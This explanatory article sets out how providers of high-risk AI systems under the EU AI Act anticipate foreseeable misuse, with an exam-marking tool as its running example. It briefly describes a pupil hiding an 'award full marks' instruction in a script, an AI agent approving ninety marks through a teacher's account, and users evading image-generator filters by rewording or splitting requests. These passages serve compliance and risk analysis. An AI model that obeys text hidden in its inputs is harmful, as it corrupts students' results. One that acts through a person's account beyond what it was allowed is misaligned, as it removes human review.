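# How providers identify and document foreseeable misuse of high-risk AI systems

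## What is foreseeable misuse, and who has to plan for it?

Foreseeable misuse is the use of a product in a way its maker did not intend but could have predicted. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require companies that sell AI systems for certain sensitive purposes to anticipate such misuse, and to assess and reduce the harm it could do. Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

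Suppose a company sells schools a tool that reads exam scripts and proposes a mark for each. It tells them that the marks are advisory and that a teacher must read every script and decide. A teacher with ninety scripts and one free evening copies the proposed marks straight into the register. The software has not malfunctioned, and the teacher means no harm, but the company designed the tool on the assumption that a person would catch its mistakes, and the teacher did not check the marks.

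The mistakes can be large. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which an AI model and a human marker differed by 40 marks out of 100 on one essay. The AI models tended to give weak essays higher marks than people did, and strong essays lower marks. A student at Amity Regional High School in the United States described a smaller failure in CT Mirror (2026). An AI tool gave two psychology answers one point out of three, apparently because the question asked for "at least one" piece of evidence and the tool treated that as a maximum. A teacher reading the answers would probably have noticed the mistake.

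There is also some evidence that the teacher's shortcut is predictable. InternetUA's *Вчителі довіряють ШІ, навіть коли він помиляється* (2026) describes an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. The teachers accepted unfairly low marks more readily when an AI system had set them than when a colleague had. Younger teachers, those with advanced degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to object, so selling only to skilled users may not solve the problem. The experiment does not show how often teachers in real schools skip the check, but a company would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the behaviour.

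### The two definitions

Under the Act, a provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Whether a use counts as misuse depends on what the provider intended the system for.

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy of the text as amended in 2026, defines both terms. Point 12 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's own instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation (the file that shows authorities how the system meets the law). Point 13 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a system "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose", if people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour or the system's "interaction with other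 systems" could lead to it. Those other systems can be AI systems too.

The last part also covers misuse that involves no action by a teacher. For example, the school's records software might import the proposed marks every night and store them as final.

Misuse can be intentional or unintentional, according to a note to the definition in CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026). It therefore includes both a teacher who manipulates the tool to benefit a favourite class and a tired teacher who misuses it by mistake. It is harder to determine how predictable the behaviour has to be, because the definition only uses the word "reasonably".

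Providers have a motive to describe a system's intended purpose narrowly, because that description determines whether the strict rules apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this. Under the draft, excluding a sensitive use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. If a provider presents a system as good for nearly everything and sets no consistent limits, the system counts as intended for sensitive uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A predictable use that the provider fails to rule out clearly may therefore be part of the intended purpose rather than misuse. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

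### Who has to plan

The school in the example is the deployer, the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional setting. Deployers have their own duties, but the provider is responsible for predicting misuse before release.

According to the European Commission, a deployer can take on a provider's obligations by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A school that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to grade final exams could fall under the third case, and would then have to do the misuse analysis itself.

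It might not have to do so alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the original provider to help the new one, including by supplying sufficient technical documentation, giving access for testing, and disclosing known limitations and failure modes. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Many makers of general-purpose tools will presumably include such a statement, and a school that ignores it will take on a provider's obligations without access to what the original provider knows about the system.

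### Which systems count as high-risk

There are two routes into the high-risk category, and the misuse analysis is compulsory only for systems that arrive by one of them.

One route to high-risk status is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route a little. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

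The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses named under each area count as high-risk. The exam tool is one of them, because the European Commission's examples include a system that analyses tests counting towards a final evaluation and proposes grades. A tool that only proposes grades is still high-risk, and a provider cannot change that by requiring a teacher to approve each mark, because human involvement does not alter the system's purpose. Exemptions exist for minor tasks, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given.

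A pronunciation app that only gives students feedback falls outside the list. A teacher might predictably misuse that feedback to set final grades, with the same consequences for the student as in the exam case, yet the Act does not require the app's provider to consider this. The rule on vague product descriptions and the rule that can turn a deployer into a provider close part of this gap, but the app's provider still has no duty to consider the misuse if its paperwork is clear and consistent.

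### The risk management cycle

For systems inside the category, the planning takes place in what Article 9 of the Act calls a risk management system. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, comes down to a loop:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For the exam tool, one is a wrong mark that costs a student a university place.
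2. Estimate and evaluate those risks, both in the intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Risk here combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be.
3. Control them, starting with the design. Where the provider cannot remove a risk by design, it adds safeguards, and it also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must judge whatever remains, the residual risk, to be acceptable.
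4. Test the system against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand, at the latest before it goes on sale.
5. Monitor experience from actual use, and evaluate any further risks that show up there.
6. Repeat all of this for as long as the system is in use.

Because of the order within step 3, a provider cannot go straight to a sentence in the manual reminding teachers that marks are advisory if a design change is technically feasible. Such a reminder is the weakest kind of control against misuse. A design change could be to hide the exam tool's proposed mark until the teacher has entered one.

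Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. It does not, for example, require a software company to hire more teachers for an overworked school.

Providers must control the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them, although the drafting is slightly odd on this point. The step on identifying risks mentions only the intended purpose. Misuse first appears in the step on estimating risks, and the step on adopting controls refers back to the identification step. Under a very literal reading, a provider would have to evaluate the risks of misuse but could then ignore them. The later paragraph on controls rules this out because it covers risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps. The CEN-CENELEC draft sensibly gives reasonably foreseeable misuse its own heading under risk identification, directly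 after intended purpose.

The Act is less clear about whether providers must test for misuse. Article 9 ties both the test results and the thresholds to the intended purpose, and does not explicitly require testing under misuse. A provider could test the exam tool only with attentive teachers and argue that it had tested as the Act requires. It would still have to explain how it had judged the risk from inattentive teachers to be acceptable.

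### Standards, and where the idea came from

Article 9 does not specify how many misuses a provider must look for or how much risk is acceptable. Much of this detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are a type of European technical standard. Once a harmonised standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show for itself that it meets those requirements.

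The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The risk management standard, which matters most for misuse, was out for comment as a draft in May 2026 and does not yet give a presumption of conformity. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, and the final version may not either.

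CEN-CENELEC describe the draft as resting on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management", and they take its definition of the risk management file (the set of records the process produces) unchanged from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The concept of misuse also comes from product safety. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive defined reasonably foreseeable misuse, and its 2017 Medical Device Regulation required manufacturers to evaluate risks in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Makers of cutting machines have long had to assume that an operator in a hurry, much like the teacher with ninety scripts, will take shortcuts such as reaching past the guard to clear a jam.

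Those industries have methods for finding such behaviour before release, and AI providers can borrow them. These methods are harder to apply to fundamental rights, because harms such as an unfair grade or a wrongly rejected job application have no severity scale comparable to the one for physical injuries, where a bruise clearly ranks below an amputation.

### When the duties start

As of December 2026, no provider has to run the Article 9 cycle. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the exam tool, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. For these products,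 the Commission may also lift individual duties where the product's own law already protects people equally well, and it has to specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

The same amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the Act, including Article 9, does not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for manufacturers of AI-controlled machines to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

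A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include tools sold to state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption creates a poor incentive, because a provider that learns teachers are copying marks unread could lose the exemption by redesigning the tool to stop them.

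One rule about foreseeable misuse already applies, though it is outside the high-risk chapter. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system has another purpose still breaks the ban if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and if the safeguards, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", are inadequate. Makers of image generators may well be the first companies to defend their predictions of misuse before an authority under the Act.

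## Where does the law draw the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable misuse?

The AI Act does not list foreseeable misuses or set a probability above which a misuse counts as foreseeable. The closest thing to a test is in Recital 65, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. It states that a provider should cover uses that fall outside the intended purpose and the instructions but "may nevertheless be reasonably expected to result from readily predictable human behaviour". The provider has to predict that behaviour for the particular system, given its characteristics and the way people use it.

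### What counts as readily predictable

The phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" comes from the 2006 Machinery Directive and suits a workshop well. An engineer who has watched people clear jams knows that some operator will reach past a guard, even though nobody can tell which one or on which day. The prediction is about a kind of behaviour, so the company that sells the exam-marking tool also does not need to know which teacher will copy the proposed marks unread.

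Predictable behaviour can also be rare. Even if only one teacher in five hundred would raise the mark of a colleague's child, the behaviour is easy to predict because the motive is obvious. Its rarity matters later, when the provider combines the probability of harm with its severity. A provider that discards rare behaviour at the start never assesses how severe the harm would be.

The reference to the particular system both adds to and limits what the provider must consider. A list of misuses copied from a template is unlikely to be enough, because teachers are likely to use an exam-marking tool with an "accept all" button differently from one that shows its comments first and its mark last. But the provider can leave out conduct that has nothing to do with its product, such as unfair marking by a teacher who would have been unfair when marking by hand.

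The recital is narrower than the binding definition in Article 3, which requires only that the behaviour be "reasonably foreseeable" and also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems. The recital's phrase "readily predictable" suggests behaviour that comes to mind quickly, while "reasonably foreseeable" could include behaviour a provider would discover only by looking for it. A provider accused of missing a misuse will presumably quote the recital, but this is a weak defence because the EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles and does not let a recital narrow an article.

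In their 2025 analysis of Article 9, Schneeberger, Hötzendörfer and Tschohl judge foreseeability by what an informed average person who actually carries out the risk management would foresee. On that view, a provider cannot excuse itself by showing that its own team never thought of the misuse, though authorities cannot expect the team to have had exceptional foresight.

The provider must predict the behaviour of all relevant users, according to a note in the CEN-CENELEC draft standard. For the exam tool, these would include experienced examiners, substitute teachers in their first week and the administrators who enter the marks. A company that has observed only the enthusiastic teachers in its pilot schools has probably not observed the users it needs to. It is unclear whether pupils count as "relevant" users, since they never log in.

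The line also moves over time. Article 9 covers known risks as well as foreseeable ones, so once a school has reported a misuse, the provider can no longer treat it as unforeseeable. (Courts have the reverse problem, because a misuse that has already happened tends to look more predictable than it was.)

### Mistakes, shortcuts, abuse and attacks

A teacher might upload one class's scripts with another class's marking scheme. This is a use error, meaning a user action whose result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. It is doubtful that this counts as misuse, because the teacher was trying to follow the instructions. The distinction hardly matters for the risk assessment, which covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, but it matters for testing, because Article 9 ties the tests to the intended purpose. A provider that classifies every slip as misuse could argue that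 it has less to test. The better reading is that ordinary slips belong to the intended use, because the intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and people using the exam tool will sometimes be tired.

The easiest misuse to classify as foreseeable is a teacher copying the system's marks without reading the scripts. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that helps the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Because the Act describes this tendency, a provider can hardly claim that the teacher's behaviour was unforeseeable.

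Responsibility is less clear when the deployer repurposes the system. A head teacher might use the exam tool's marks to decide which staff to promote, which is easy to predict because the school already has the marks. A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose, but as the European Commission summarises this rule in its draft guidelines, it applies to systems that were not high-risk before. The exam tool is already high-risk, so the company seems to remain responsible for a use it never wanted, unless the school also puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may settle the question. Until then, a provider of one high-risk system would be wise to ask which other sensitive uses its output could serve.

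Under the draft standard, misuse can be foreseeable even if it is deliberate, and the ban on AI-generated intimate images, discussed below, rests on the same view. For example, a teacher might rerun a favourite pupil's script through the marking tool until it gives a good mark. Motive and ease are better guides to foreseeability than intent. Favouritism is common in schools, and rerunning a script takes a minute. Rebuilding the software to mark down pupils of one religion would also be misuse, but a provider could not readily predict that a teacher would have the skill and make the effort to do it, and there may be little it could do in the design to prevent it.

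Attacks by outsiders fall partly under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their weaknesses. Someone who breaks into the server and changes the marks is not using the exam tool in any ordinary sense, so this belongs under cybersecurity. A pupil who writes "award full marks" in tiny letters at the foot of the page, hoping the model will take it as an instruction, is harder to classify, because the pupil has handed in a script like everyone else. It seems safest to treat this trick as both an attack and a foreseeable misuse.

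Providers may prefer to treat pupils' manipulation of a system to get better marks only as an attack. Under the amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, a system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This does not extend to Article 9, and proof of good cybersecurity would not show that the provider had considered this kind of misuse.

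In the last case, the misuse comes from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, rather than from a person. A school tells the agent to get all marks registered by Friday, and the agent approves ninety of them through the teacher's account. The recital's phrase about human behaviour fits this case badly, but Article 3 expressly includes interaction with other AI systems. No provider can test its product against every agent on the market, so it is hard to say which interactions a provider should foresee. One workable limit would be the connections that the provider itself offers. If the tool has an interface for other software, or an approval button that software can press as easily as a person can, the provider should expect software to use it.

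### Does the duty to control risks extend to misuse?

The steps in Article 9(2) are not quite consistent. Misuse appears only in point (b), which covers estimating risks, but point (d) ties the control measures to point (a), which mentions only the intended purpose. Read literally, the exam company would have to estimate how many pupils lose a university place when teachers copy marks without checking them, but would not have to do anything to reduce that number.

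A company facing a large fine for breaching Article 9 could argue that the text should have made its duty clear. It could also point out that the legislators included misuse in point (b) but not in point (a), which could make the omission look deliberate.

The arguments on the other side are stronger, and the duty to control risks almost certainly covers misuse, though the Court of Justice has yet to rule on it. Article 9(5), the later paragraph on controls, has wider wording, and Article 14 requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks in foreseeable misuse as well as in intended use. It is also hard to see how a provider could estimate a risk without having identified it. Recital 65 leaves little doubt about what the legislators wanted, because it has the provider implement mitigation measures "in light of their intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse". Recitals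 may properly be used to choose between two readings of an article, and this one does not narrow the article.

The recital makes one concession to providers, but its meaning is unclear. Providers should not have to carry out "specific additional training" for the system to address foreseeable misuse, though the recital encourages them to consider it where necessary and appropriate. "Training" could mean further training of the AI model. In that case, the exam company would not have to retrain its model to ignore instructions hidden in scripts, although it could still filter the text before the model reads it. "Training" could also mean training for people, in which case the company would not have to run courses for teachers on the dangers of trusting the tool.

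Neither meaning fits easily with Article 9. The article lists training for deployers among the controls, where appropriate, and it also requires providers to remove risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, which might well involve retraining a model. Under either meaning, the concession cannot be very large, because the remaining risk must still be acceptable and the article prevails over the recital. If training were the only way to make the risk acceptable, the provider would have to do the training or keep the system off the market.

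### How much searching is reasonable?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have required providers to identify foreseeable risks. The final text limits the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" risks. The change matters because identifying risks costs money, and a provider has to stop at some point. For example, a company that keeps observing teachers use an exam tool will keep finding new ways they misuse it.

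One school of thought takes the stopping point from the economics of accident law. There, a person acts with reasonable care by taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Applied to Article 9, the rule is that a provider keeps searching as long as the next round of search costs less than the benefit it can expect from that round. In symbols, the provider carries out round *n* if

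*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the round, *p* is the chance that it reveals a serious misuse nobody had thought of, and *L* is the harm that the provider could then prevent, less the cost of preventing it.

Suppose that the exam company can watch a fresh group of teachers at work for €8,000 a time, and that discovering a serious misuse would prevent €100,000 of harm. The first groups reveal the obvious problems, so the chance of finding something new halves with every round. (The figures are invented.)

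| Round | Cost | Chance of a new finding | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €8,000 | 40% | €40,000 |
| 2 | €8,000 | 20% | €20,000 |
| 3 | €8,000 | 10% | €10,000 |
| 4 | €8,000 | 5% | €5,000 |

The company should stop after round 3 because the fourth round adds €8,000 of cost and only €5,000 of expected benefit. The totals for all four rounds, €32,000 of cost and €75,000 of expected benefit, don't show this loss.

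This reading has decent legal support. "Reasonable" is an established term in negligence law, and courts in both common law and civil law countries apply some version of it. Supporting innovation is also one of the Act's stated aims, and a provider might drop a useful product if it had to spend more on searching than the search could save.

The table shows why two objections seem serious. The first concerns the €100,000, because an undeserved rejection from university has no market price and somebody has to decide what it is worth. If the figure were €200,000, the fourth round would be worth €10,000 and the company would have to carry it out. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024) argued for a standard of reasonableness over one of reducing risk as far as possible, but they warned that some of these judgements are hard to quantify, and that regulators with less technical knowledge may find it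 hard to challenge a precise-looking number. The second objection is that the rights at stake can conflict, as Schuett (2024) pointed out. To check whether the exam tool discriminates, the company may need more personal data about pupils, which reduces discrimination but also reduces privacy, and a single value for *L* hides that trade-off.

The other objection is that a company cannot fill in the column of percentages reliably, because it cannot know its chance of discovering a misuse it has not thought of. If the true chance in round 4 were 10%, the round would be worth its cost, but a company that wanted to stop could write down 5% to justify stopping. Earlier rounds give some guidance, because a company that is still finding new misuses in round 3 has good reason to expect more in round 4. But their results are evidence about common misuses, and a rare, catastrophic one could remain hidden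 through any number of rounds. Schuett reads the duty as limited to risks that an investigation could detect. This sensibly excludes unknowable risks, but leaves open how much a company should spend on the rest.

Under the economic reading's formula, a larger possible loss (*L*) makes more rounds of searching worthwhile, so at equal odds the maker of a surgical robot should search for longer than the maker of an exam tool. Some supporters of this reading claim, contrary to their own formula, that a provider need not search harder when the possible losses are grave, because any exploration has some small chance of uncovering a major risk.

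There is less support for applying the same reasoning to controls. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The final text requires them to do so "as far as technically feasible" and requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Schneeberger and colleagues see this change as an opening for cost-benefit analysis. But "technically feasible" does not obviously mean "worth the money", and the final Act left out an explicit reasonableness threshold that the European Parliament had proposed for this provision.

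Scholars also disagree about whether a provider may weigh its system's usefulness against its risks. This risk–utility test compares the remaining risk with the usefulness of the whole system, while a cost–benefit test compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes. The exam company might argue that a few wrong marks are acceptable because the system saves teachers time. Ebers argued in 2025 that the Act does not allow this, because its rules hardly take usefulness into account. EU medical device law, by contrast, expressly weighs risks against benefits to patients. Fraser and Bello y Villarino are more open to the idea, and note that it would also require a system of little use to be safer than a valuable one.

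The economic reading is probably most useful for helping a provider decide when to stop searching for possible misuses, since the search could go on forever. It works badly as a formula where fundamental rights are at stake, and there the provider will have to explain in words why it stopped. Some scholars think courts should mainly review how the provider reached that decision, much as they do with directors' business decisions under company law.

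### When a foreseeable use becomes an intended one

The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that misuse, by definition, falls outside a system's intended purpose. But under the same guidelines, foreseeability helps determine what that purpose is. This matters most for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whose makers rarely mention exams or job applications.

Grading final exams is a feasible and foreseeable use of a chatbot. If the vendor promotes the chatbot for any task and sets no consistent limits, the draft classes it as a high-risk system, and the vendor must run the whole Article 9 cycle. If the vendor has clearly excluded grading in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk, and a school that uses it to grade exams may become the provider instead. The legal result depends on what the vendor has written, even though the teacher does the same thing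 in both cases. The vendor also makes the initial classification itself, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities.

The Commission's reading somewhat stretches Article 3's definition of intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its materials. A vendor that never mentions exams has not obviously specified exam marking. The Commission can reply that a vendor that advertises its product for every use has specified exam marking too, but this is less convincing when the vendor has made no such claim.

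Current chatbots can attempt nearly every use on the Act's high-risk list, so almost all of them would be high-risk if feasibility and foreseeability were the only tests. A consistent set of exclusions keeps a chatbot out of the category. The guidelines therefore give vendors a strong reason to write exclusions and a much weaker reason to study what happens when people ignore them.

The Commission's guidelines still appeared to be in draft in early December 2026, so none of this is final. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

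### A ban built on foreseeable misuse

Article 5(1a), the rule on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. It is the first prohibition in the Act to depend on reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The European Commission lists this ban as the ninth prohibited practice under "unacceptable risk", a separate category from high-risk systems. An image generator can break the ban without being high-risk, and its provider cannot keep it on sale by recording the remaining risk and judging it acceptable. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%.

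A provider may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. If the system has another purpose, as most image generators do, the provider breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
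3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that somebody has observed or reported.

The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider whose system once produced a shocking image that nobody can generate again. The last condition has two parts, and a provider seems to need to meet both, so a good filter is not enough if the company ignores reports that people have found a way around it.

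Recital 12 of the amending regulation gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. This is softer than the article's "reliably prevent", and the difference could matter a good deal at scale, since a filter that stops 99% of attempts would still allow ten thousand images from a million attempts.

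Under the same recital, providers have to allow for attempts to get round the safeguards that are reasonably foreseeable and need no significant technical modification. Rewording a refused request would surely count, and so would splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Retraining a downloaded model on new images probably would not. Installing a ready-made add-on trained by somebody else falls between these cases, because it takes no skill but does change the model. The Commission may clear this up in its guidelines on the ban. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

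When somebody gets round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way it is distributed. A company that runs its generator on its own website can quickly update a filter and follow up cases of misuse, whereas a developer that has released its model for download cannot recall the copies. The recital lists open-source release as a circumstance to consider. The ban does not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

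The rule for deployers is much narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A designer who uses a badly safeguarded generator to draw landscapes does not break the ban, even though the provider may be breaking the law by selling the generator. A deployer who produces prohibited material by accident does not break it either.

Providers will need to test their safeguards, but testing those against child sexual abuse material is legally delicate. Recital 13 allows for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law recognises a defence for such work. A company may therefore need legal advice before testing its filter.

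Only part of this applies to high-risk systems. The Act uses the same definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse throughout, so the ban is good evidence that the definition can cover deliberate abuse. The limit on circumvention applies only to the ban. Refusal training is one of the example safeguards for image generators, but Recital 65 does not require it for high-risk systems, if the recital's sentence on training refers to models. An authority considering the pupil who hides instructions in an exam script could still ask whether the misuse required technical modification. The pupil needs only a pen, so the exam company would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

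## How do providers find possible misuses before release?

The AI Act doesn't list foreseeable misuses or set out a method for finding them. A provider, such as a company that sells an exam-marking tool, therefore has to choose a method, probably one from an older industry.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), a team from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, measured how little the Act supplies. They split Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations, following the Act's paragraphs and points and using the words "shall", "must" and "may" to divide passages that contained several. This gave 111 candidates. They discarded 24 that put no separate duty on a provider or deployer, such as permissions and instructions to the Commission, and kept 87.

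Four raters then sorted the 87 requirements into three groups, weighting each vote by the rater's confidence. They put 27 requirements under risks specific to AI, 40 under processes and 20 under documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 fell under processes.

The raters also named the risk behind each requirement they thought was specific to AI, and two researchers merged these labels into a list of 40 risk sources. Misuse appears there as a single entry, "unwanted misuse". This entry wouldn't help an exam company, which already knows it has to consider misuse. Some other entries are more useful because they are causes of misuse, such as automation bias and overseers who don't understand the system well enough.

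All four of the study's raters belonged to the same institution and had a background in AI engineering or research, and Schnitzer and colleagues want the study repeated with people who have legal expertise among the raters. Agreement was weakest on the category that produced the list, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One pair of raters reached only 0.46. The study also left out the recitals, including Recital 65, which refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". The list traces misuse to the general transparency rule in Article 13(1), even though Article 13(3) mentions foreseeable misuse by name. The main result probably holds despite these limits, since anyone can check that Article 9 names no particular misuse. Schnitzer and colleagues call their list a minimum and warn against treating it as a compliance checklist.

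### What the draft standard adds

The CEN-CENELEC draft on AI risk management, numbered prEN 18228, goes a step further and puts the search in order. The provider works through four steps before it estimates any risk:

1. the intended purpose
2. reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. the characteristics of the AI system that relate to risk
4. hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations

It makes sense to identify misuse after purpose, but it is less clear why misuse should come before the system's characteristics, since a characteristic can be the reason to expect a misuse. For example, the exam tool's "accept all" button is the reason to expect that teachers will accept all the marks. The draft describes risk management as iterative, so a provider can and should return to misuse (step 2) after identifying the system's characteristics (step 3).

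Most of the methods below use some version of the vocabulary in step 4. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong proposed mark. A hazardous situation exposes people to the hazard, as when a teacher copies that mark into the register without checking it. The harm might be a lost university place. Under the draft, interference with a fundamental right is a harm even if the person never notices it.

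The CEN-CENELEC definitions also widen the search a little. A user is any person who interacts with the deployed system, which arguably includes a pupil who hides an instruction in an exam script. Everyone under 18 belongs to a vulnerable group, so most of the exam tool's pupils do. To identify vulnerable groups, the provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

The clause on misuse takes up less than one page of a 71-page document, so it is unlikely to describe a method in detail. An annex gives about five pages of examples of hazards and the harms they lead to. The committee is also planning a separate checklist for AI risk management, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

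The standard is still unfinished. The committee completed the draft in December 2025, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported, and the public enquiry began in May 2026. Swedish and Finnish commenters had until July, and the German enquiry on the CEN-CENELEC draft ran until 11 November. A catalogue entry from June lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The sister standard on quality management gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, three to four months after its approval, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect four or five months before providers' first duties start in December 2027.

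The draft quality management standard failed its first vote, and the enquiry on it drew 1,288 comments. To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided to skip the final vote on any draft that passes its enquiry and have the committee deal with the enquiry comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If somebody pointed out a gap in the misuse clause in the summer of 2026, the first edition could still contain it.

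Public criticism has focused more on secrecy than on misuse. After a complaint in July 2025, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. One of its questions was whether the Commission had the in-house expertise to review the finished standards. The Commission had told the complainant that the committee shares its minutes and participant list with its participants, citing data protection and copyright. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration (case record published with the European Commission's 2026 reply). The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, still asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

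### Methods that start from the person

The cheapest method is a short list of ways in which people behave. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, gives designers such a list. To use it, an analyst writes down every task people do with the product, goes through the prompts for each task, and records any behaviour that could lead to harm. Four of the prompts transfer easily to the exam tool:

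| Prompt | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Inattention or carelessness | A teacher with two classes open enters marks for the wrong one |
| Reflex when something goes wrong | The screen freezes, and a second click on "accept all" approves the next batch too |
| Path of least resistance | A teacher copies the marks unread |
| Pressure to keep working | Results are due on Friday, so the school skips its second check |

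A provider that spends an afternoon working through this list will probably find most of the common, innocent misuses. The list is much less useful for finding deliberate misuses, and it doesn't help with software that interacts with other software. The prompts also don't show where in the work a behaviour will occur.

Task analysis does show this. The medical device standard IEC 62366-1 builds it into a longer process for finding use errors, which runs roughly as follows:

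1. Describe the users, the setting and the way they will use the device.
2. Break the job into small steps. For the exam tool, these might be opening the script, reading it, looking at the proposed mark, comparing, and accepting or changing it.
3. At each step, ask what the user has to perceive, understand and do, and how each of these could go wrong.
4. Turn each serious failure into a scenario that runs from the user's action to the harm.
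5. Select the scenarios to test with real users.

Step 3 sorts use errors by their cause. A teacher who overlooks a warning icon has made a perception error. One who takes "87% confidence" for a mark of 87 has made a cognition error, and one who clicks on the wrong pupil's row has made an action error. The remedy depends on the cause. A bigger icon, for example, would not help the teacher who mistook the confidence figure for a mark.

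The medical device standard IEC 62366-1 separates normal use, which includes use errors, from "abnormal use", a deliberate violation that no reasonable change to the user interface would prevent. Its process can help to identify abnormal use, but it does not assess or reduce the resulting risks. The AI Act has no such exclusion for deliberate misuse. If a teacher could rerun a favourite pupil's script until the mark improved, an AI provider that copied this process unchanged would not assess or reduce that risk if it decided that no interface could prevent it.

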